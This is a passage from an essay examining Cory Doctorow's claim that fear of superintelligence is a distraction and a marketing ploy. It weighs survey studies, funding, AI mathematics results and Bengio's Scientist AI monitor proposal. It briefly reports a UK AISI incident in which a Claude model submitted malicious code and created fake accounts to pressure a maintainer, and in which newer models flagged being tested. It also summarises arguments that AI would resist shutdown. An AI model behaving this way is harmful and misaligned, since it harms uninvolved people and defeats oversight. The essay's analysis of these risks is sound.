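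One result in the second study supported Doctorow's view. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some results would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). They then ran a larger third study, in which the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Based on the reported p-value, the true effect in that study plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, which makes a drop as big as the earlier one unlikely.

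*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously, in an announcement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but an editor who puts one on the front page has to move the other inside. Reading five headlines once is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

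Other research suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups that want more public pressure on AI, report that campaigns built around existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, doomers who want popular support have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

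### What legislators and newsrooms do

Doctorow's complaint is mainly about who sets the agenda, which a survey of the public can't settle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simple claim that fear of future AI distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites researchers who think influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

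In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the institutional version as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

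On investment, they note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. On executives, they point out that powerful industries usually play down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. On legislation, their main example is California, where talk of extinction did not capture the agenda. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills there on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

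They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased data out of a training set may do little to stop a future system from pursuing the wrong goals. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their examples are easy to check. However, the examples mostly show that attention to present harms held steady or grew. It might have grown faster in 2023 if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no way to test that.

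Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing when they defend the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which concentrated on existential risk. They compare it to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of habitat loss. But a summit has limited time, and someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm could fairly ask why the prime minister didn't spend that time on her problem. International meetings would be a better place than public opinion for Doctorow to look for evidence that fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms.

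Whether such a summit is a distraction also depends on how big the future risk is. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". This wording implies, without argument, that the future risk is not a real one. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is one in ten million, the expected number of deaths is 800, and politicians have more pressing things to do. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected number is 80 million, and it seems politicians should at least hold a summit, provided that it achieves something. People who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, and studies of headlines can't resolve that disagreement.

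### Who gains from the fear

Some people who warned about AI have become very rich from it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety. Their company has since become very valuable, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Effective altruism's donors invested early. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who funds work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, took part. Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million the following year.

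Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes simple greed a less likely motive, but it also means charities hoping for the money will do better if the share price rises. An AI-safety organisation in that position may find it awkward to call for Anthropic to shut down. Doctorow's suspicion is reasonable here even if nobody is lying.

But many AI investors hate doom talk, which they should welcome if it were simply good for business. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, published a manifesto in October 2023 that, according to Citation Needed, portrays people who want guardrails on technology as no better than murderers. Meta was spending billions on AI when Nick Clegg, then in charge of its global affairs, made an argument that sounds a lot like Doctorow's. He said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and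 dismissed much of the rest as speculation.

Political donations show the same split. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans from the largest AI developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. At that point, with most of the 2026 campaign still to come, the side that dismissed AI risk had several times as much money.

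Brockman's donations can also support Doctorow's argument. In May 2023 Altman signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Brockman, the president of Altman's company, was funding a campaign to defeat people who wanted to regulate AI. That contrast is some reason to treat Altman's warning as publicity. The same reasoning works less well for Anthropic, which funded the other side. But companies can also profit from regulation, according to Andreessen. In a 2023 essay he compared some AI-risk campaigners to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because rules that only large companies can afford to follow protect those companies from competitors.

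Doctorow thinks AI companies spread fear to attract investment, and Andreessen thinks they spread it to attract regulation. Both could be right about some executives, but that would show nothing about the risk itself. A company that sells flood barriers makes more money when people fear floods. That is a good reason to have its flood maps checked by someone who doesn't sell barriers, but it isn't evidence about whether the river will rise.

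Some people with less to sell are worried too. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of big business, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to criticising it. They may be right that Sanders is mistaken, but he isn't trying to raise money for AI.

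Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, also doesn't fit the marketing theory well. He runs Lawzero, an initiative to develop safe, open AI as a public good. After they appeared together in Montreal in April 2026, Doctorow described worrying about intelligent AI as "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", but he didn't accuse Bengio of selling anything. Doctorow said the artificial lifeforms that frighten him are limited liability corporations, which people created and no longer control. He proposed that Bengio's side help build open, auditable public technology to defeat them now, and promised that if an "evil god" still looms afterwards, he will help to fight that too. Bengio might like the technology, but he could agree to tackle corporations first only if he thought there was time to deal with AI afterwards.

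## Whether superintelligence is too unlikely to plan for

Doctorow offers to deal with superintelligence last because he doesn't think it is coming. He has said so since at least 2020, and most of his case against longtermists and AI doomers depends on this belief. If he is right, money spent guarding against superintelligence is wasted, however sincere the donor.

### Horses and engines

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a programmer write out its rules. In his column *Full Employment*, Doctorow says he doesn't see how better machine learning would lead to a general AI, one able to do whatever human minds can, any more than breeding faster horses would lead to an internal combustion engine.

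He adds that even a general AI wouldn't cause mass unemployment, because climate change will create 200 to 300 years of work for everyone who wants it. People will have to move coastal cities inland, replace flights with high-speed trains and care for hundreds of millions of displaced people. He doesn't think a brilliant AI could eliminate this work, because the oceans have already absorbed enough heat to flood the coasts. He says governments can create the money to hire people for it if private companies don't want to.

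But the work that climate change creates won't necessarily go to people. If machines could do everything a person can do for less money, they could move the cities too. Doctorow's proposal for government jobs is a better answer, because a government can choose to employ people even when machines are cheaper. Neither argument addresses the doomers' main worry, which is that AI will kill them.

In *The real AI fight* (2023), Doctorow compared expecting superintelligence to expecting horses to become a locomotive. He returned to the analogy in Pluralistic's *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy* (2026), where he said that expecting a superintelligence from a "word-guessing program" is like expecting a mare to give birth to a locomotive. In *History is something you do* (October 2026), he called that expectation a "fanciful leap". He also brought up 300 years of full employment again,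 this time as something we could choose to create.

In the analogy, we know horses can't turn into engines because we understand how both work, but nobody has a comparable account of what general intelligence requires and machine learning lacks. AI researchers also aren't limited to improving a single training method. Language models first learn to predict the next word, but developers then train them further by rewarding correct solutions to problems, which can teach them methods that nobody wrote down.

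Doctorow's October post also makes his confidence harder to understand. He calls the idea of a predictable future dismal because it leaves people no power to change anything, and he attacks "inevitabilism", the claim that we must accept whatever technology companies are building. Someone who thinks the future is that open should be reluctant to rule out superintelligence. His criticism of inevitabilism also doesn't apply to the campaigners who want to stop companies from building superintelligence.

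In *Skynet Ascendant*, a 2015 column for *Locus*, Doctorow said that people's fear of AI was far out of proportion to its performance. He said that Google's self-driving cars worked only on roads that people had mapped by hand, and that targeted advertising was terrible. This is a better argument than his horse analogy because it gives a standard that AI could meet or fail to meet.

### What AI could do by late 2026

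On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on 372 open mathematical problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. For 42% of the problems, the model also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

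One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all have real part 1/2, and which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never excluded a strip of any fixed width. The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that within two months there were AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original, and of "problems of similar stature".

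AI agents also do long software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

AI models have also started to do AI research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave them 92 pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE*, the best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and the researchers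 estimated that people would agree 77% of the time.

These results are very hard to reconcile with Doctorow's analogy. A horse that could pull a 2,000-tonne train would do a locomotive's job, even without pistons. By the standard Doctorow used in 2015, AI's performance has caught up with much of the fear.

AI's results in mathematics don't show that superintelligence is coming, or coming soon. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a model's proofs, which it can't do for a foreign policy or a novel. Forecasts also vary widely. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050.

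As far as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows, the mathematics has no direct practical use yet either, but he argues in *The Mathocalypse* that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics eventually benefits science and technology. He also wants his colleagues to press AI companies about the pace of progress and about preventing a catastrophe. At least one expert who takes these results seriously has therefore drawn the conclusion that Doctorow resists.

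In *Separable*, Doctorow (2026) compares AI companies' mathematical achievements to the shows that Thomas Edison staged between 1915 and 1925, in which audiences mistook a phonograph behind a curtain for a live performer. The audiences had never heard music without a musician, but once they had, they learned to notice the hiss. Doctorow says many of us have learned to spot a chatbot's prose in the same way. He writes that "no one is home inside the AI" and calls the companies' achievements "extremely flash demos" meant to keep investors' money coming, though he accepts that mathematicians, unlike most people, are qualified to judge them.

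The comparison works for prose, which can sound human without any thought behind it. It works badly for a computer-checked proof, which is equally valid whoever or whatever produced it. Loudspeakers also have no minds, yet recorded sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930.

### Consciousness, capability and danger

Doctorow often treats three questions about AI as one. In *The real AI fight*, he says the whole debate assumes that more data and computing power will create a conscious being, which will then inevitably become a "superbeing". In September 2026 he was still describing people who feared that the program would "awaken and devour the human race". Whether an AI has experiences, whether it can do most intellectual work and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and the usual argument for AI risk depends only on the last two.

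That argument starts from the prediction that developers will build systems that plan and act better than people do. Developers can't yet specify exactly what they want such a system to pursue, or check reliably what it has learned to pursue, so it may end up with the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. A capable enough system with the wrong goal would then have a reason to acquire resources and resist correction. People can dispute every step, but none requires the system to feel anything, just as a chess program can take a queen without feeling hostile.

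The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a modest example in its October 2026 report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful.

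The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it doesn't show what an ordinary customer would encounter. The harm involved was also far smaller than a world-ending catastrophe. But the attack would have caused the maintainer a problem whether or not the model was conscious, and a system that can identify harmful behaviour and still engage in it is a small version of what safety researchers fear. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also produced more statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

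### Is it Pascal's wager?

In April 2026 Doctorow appeared in Montreal with the writer and activist Astra Taylor and Yoshua Bengio. As Doctorow recounts in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Bengio expected AI to become far more powerful, and warned that without a public-spirited version, the resulting manipulation, surveillance and chaos could threaten civilisation. Bengio said several times that the mere possibility made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow told the audience that he wasn't worried about any of this. Bengio's argument reminded him of Pascal's wager, but he didn't say so at the event.

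Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should try to believe in God even if you doubt that he exists. If he exists, believing gains you an infinite reward, and if he doesn't, you lose only some earthly pleasures. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so it makes no difference whether the chance that God exists is one in two or one in a trillion. That is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, since the same reasoning would support any other god who promised heaven.

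Bengio had already answered the charge in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he replied that the case for precautions doesn't rely on a minute probability. Many of his colleagues agree that the probability isn't minute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a median chance of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Other estimates are much lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has put the risk below 0.01%.

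These differences matter a great deal, as they wouldn't in Pascal's wager. Suppose that some precaution removes a hundredth of whatever risk there is, and count only the 8 billion people alive now:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000,000 |
| 0.38% | about 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 |

Nobody knows whether a given precaution removes a hundredth of the risk, and the percentages are opinions rather than measurements. Someone who accepts LeCun's figure can reasonably decide that most precautions cost too much. But we also weigh risk against the cost of precautions for earthquakes and pandemics, and doing so doesn't require infinite stakes or the vast future populations that longtermists include in their calculations.

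Doctorow raises a different objection to the wager, asking "how do you know when you've lost?" He says that humanity has spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to summon a god from a word-guessing program, and that no god has appeared. Sam Altman wants another $2 trillion or $3 trillion. Elon Musk talks about taking the planets apart to capture all the sun's energy, and Doctorow asks why anyone who went that far would stop at one sun.

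This is a good question for investors, but Bengio didn't make that bet. Companies have spent the $1.4 trillion on building AI. The precautions Bengio wants are a separate and much smaller expense, and wanting them doesn't make him responsible for what the companies spend. *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (Doctorow, July 2026) gives the same figure as the amount that "AI boosters" had spent on the promise of putting people out of work. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, started in 2025 with about $30 million, or roughly one dollar for every $47,000 of that spending.

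The charge is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both began with people who thought that AI could be disastrous and concluded that careful people should therefore build it first. They treat the danger as a reason to spend, so they can justify more spending as the technology becomes more frightening. Doctorow is right to ask what would make them stop.

Doctorow could also ask what evidence should make a doomer worry less. A reasonable answer might be several years in which much more computing power produced hardly any new abilities. Doctorow should have an answer to the opposite question, but he doesn't say what an AI would have to do to convince him that he had lost his side of the bet.

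### What Bengio is building

Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the idea behind LawZero in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think the danger comes mainly from agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, because an agent may deceive people or resist being switched off if that helps it reach its goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty.

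Such a system could help with research and also supervise an agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was above a set limit. It isn't clear that this would work. A company that wants an AI to run its warehouse may have little use for one that only answers questions, and the supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions planned by a system as capable as itself. But Bengio is trying to make AI less like the thing Doctorow accuses doomers of trying to summon.

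### Corporations as artificial lifeforms

Long before his argument with Bengio, Doctorow claimed that corporations are artificial lifeforms beyond our control. In *Skynet Ascendant* he argued that our fear of AI reveals a present-day fear of corporations. He described people as a corporation's "inconvenient gut-flora", which it needs in general but can replace individually, and said that corporations are neither hostile nor sympathetic to us.

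In *Machina economicus*, an April 2025 post on Pluralistic, Doctorow credits the novelist Charlie Stross with calling a corporation a "slow AI". He also repeats the writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that executives who say they are terrified of AI are really terrified of the companies they nominally run. In *Rights for robots*, a Pluralistic post published the day before the one about Bengio, Doctorow argues that American courts made a disastrous mistake when they gave corporations some of the rights of persons, and that giving chatbots such rights would repeat it.

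Doctorow exaggerates when he says that the law forbids corporations to treat people with empathy, because American courts give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for a company. But the comparison is useful, and it undermines what he says about AI. He calls corporations a threat to the human race even though they aren't conscious. He thinks they are dangerous because they are powerful, pursue the wrong goal and are hard to stop, which are the same reasons doomers give for fearing AI.

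They can add that corporations have weaknesses an AI might lack. A corporation is made up of people, who can strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and who stop work at night. If we have struggled to control corporations, which are a kind of slow AI, we have little reason to be relaxed about faster AIs that run as software.

Doctorow wants to fight the corporations by building "international digital public goods", meaning free, open and auditable software to replace the American products that other countries depend on. He warns that President Trump could order John Deere to switch off a country's tractors, or cut Denmark off from Microsoft's and Apple's software to take Greenland. He calls this an existential risk. It would be a catastrophe for Denmark, but one that Danes would recover from, unlike extinction.

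The offer is friendlier than what Doctorow wrote in 2023, when he accused the "AI safety" crowd of making a "self-serving marketing claim". In April 2026 he recognised "kindred spirits" among the doomers, who share his worry about corporations too powerful to regulate. He was harsher again by July, when he called the AI-safety world "a key piece of the AI hype machine", and in September he described even the sincere AI bosses as "Singularity-crazed maniacs". He seems to be kinder to doomers he has met.

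The two sides want some of the same things. Laws that open AI companies to outside inspection would help Doctorow expose products that don't work and help Bengio find ones that are dangerously capable. Doctorow points out that breaking up or bankrupting the largest companies could also slow the race to superintelligence, because the people trying to build it would run out of money.

But Doctorow wants to defeat the corporations first and address AI afterwards if it still looks dangerous, which could take too long. By his own account, IBM held off the US government's antitrust lawyers for twelve years, and that was only one company. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many of his colleagues, gave 2040 as his median date for the full automation of work. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would become better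 than any human expert before 2029. If a campaign against the corporations began now and took twelve years, it would end in 2038. By then, AI might already be better at software development than the developers in Doctorow's campaign, and possibly in charge of the corporations.

Openness is another difficulty. If a developer publishes the full contents of a trained model, anyone can run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing everything would be fine for tractor software but reckless for a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon. Doctorow and Bengio could therefore agree that inspectors should be able to examine such a model and still disagree about whether its developer should publish it.
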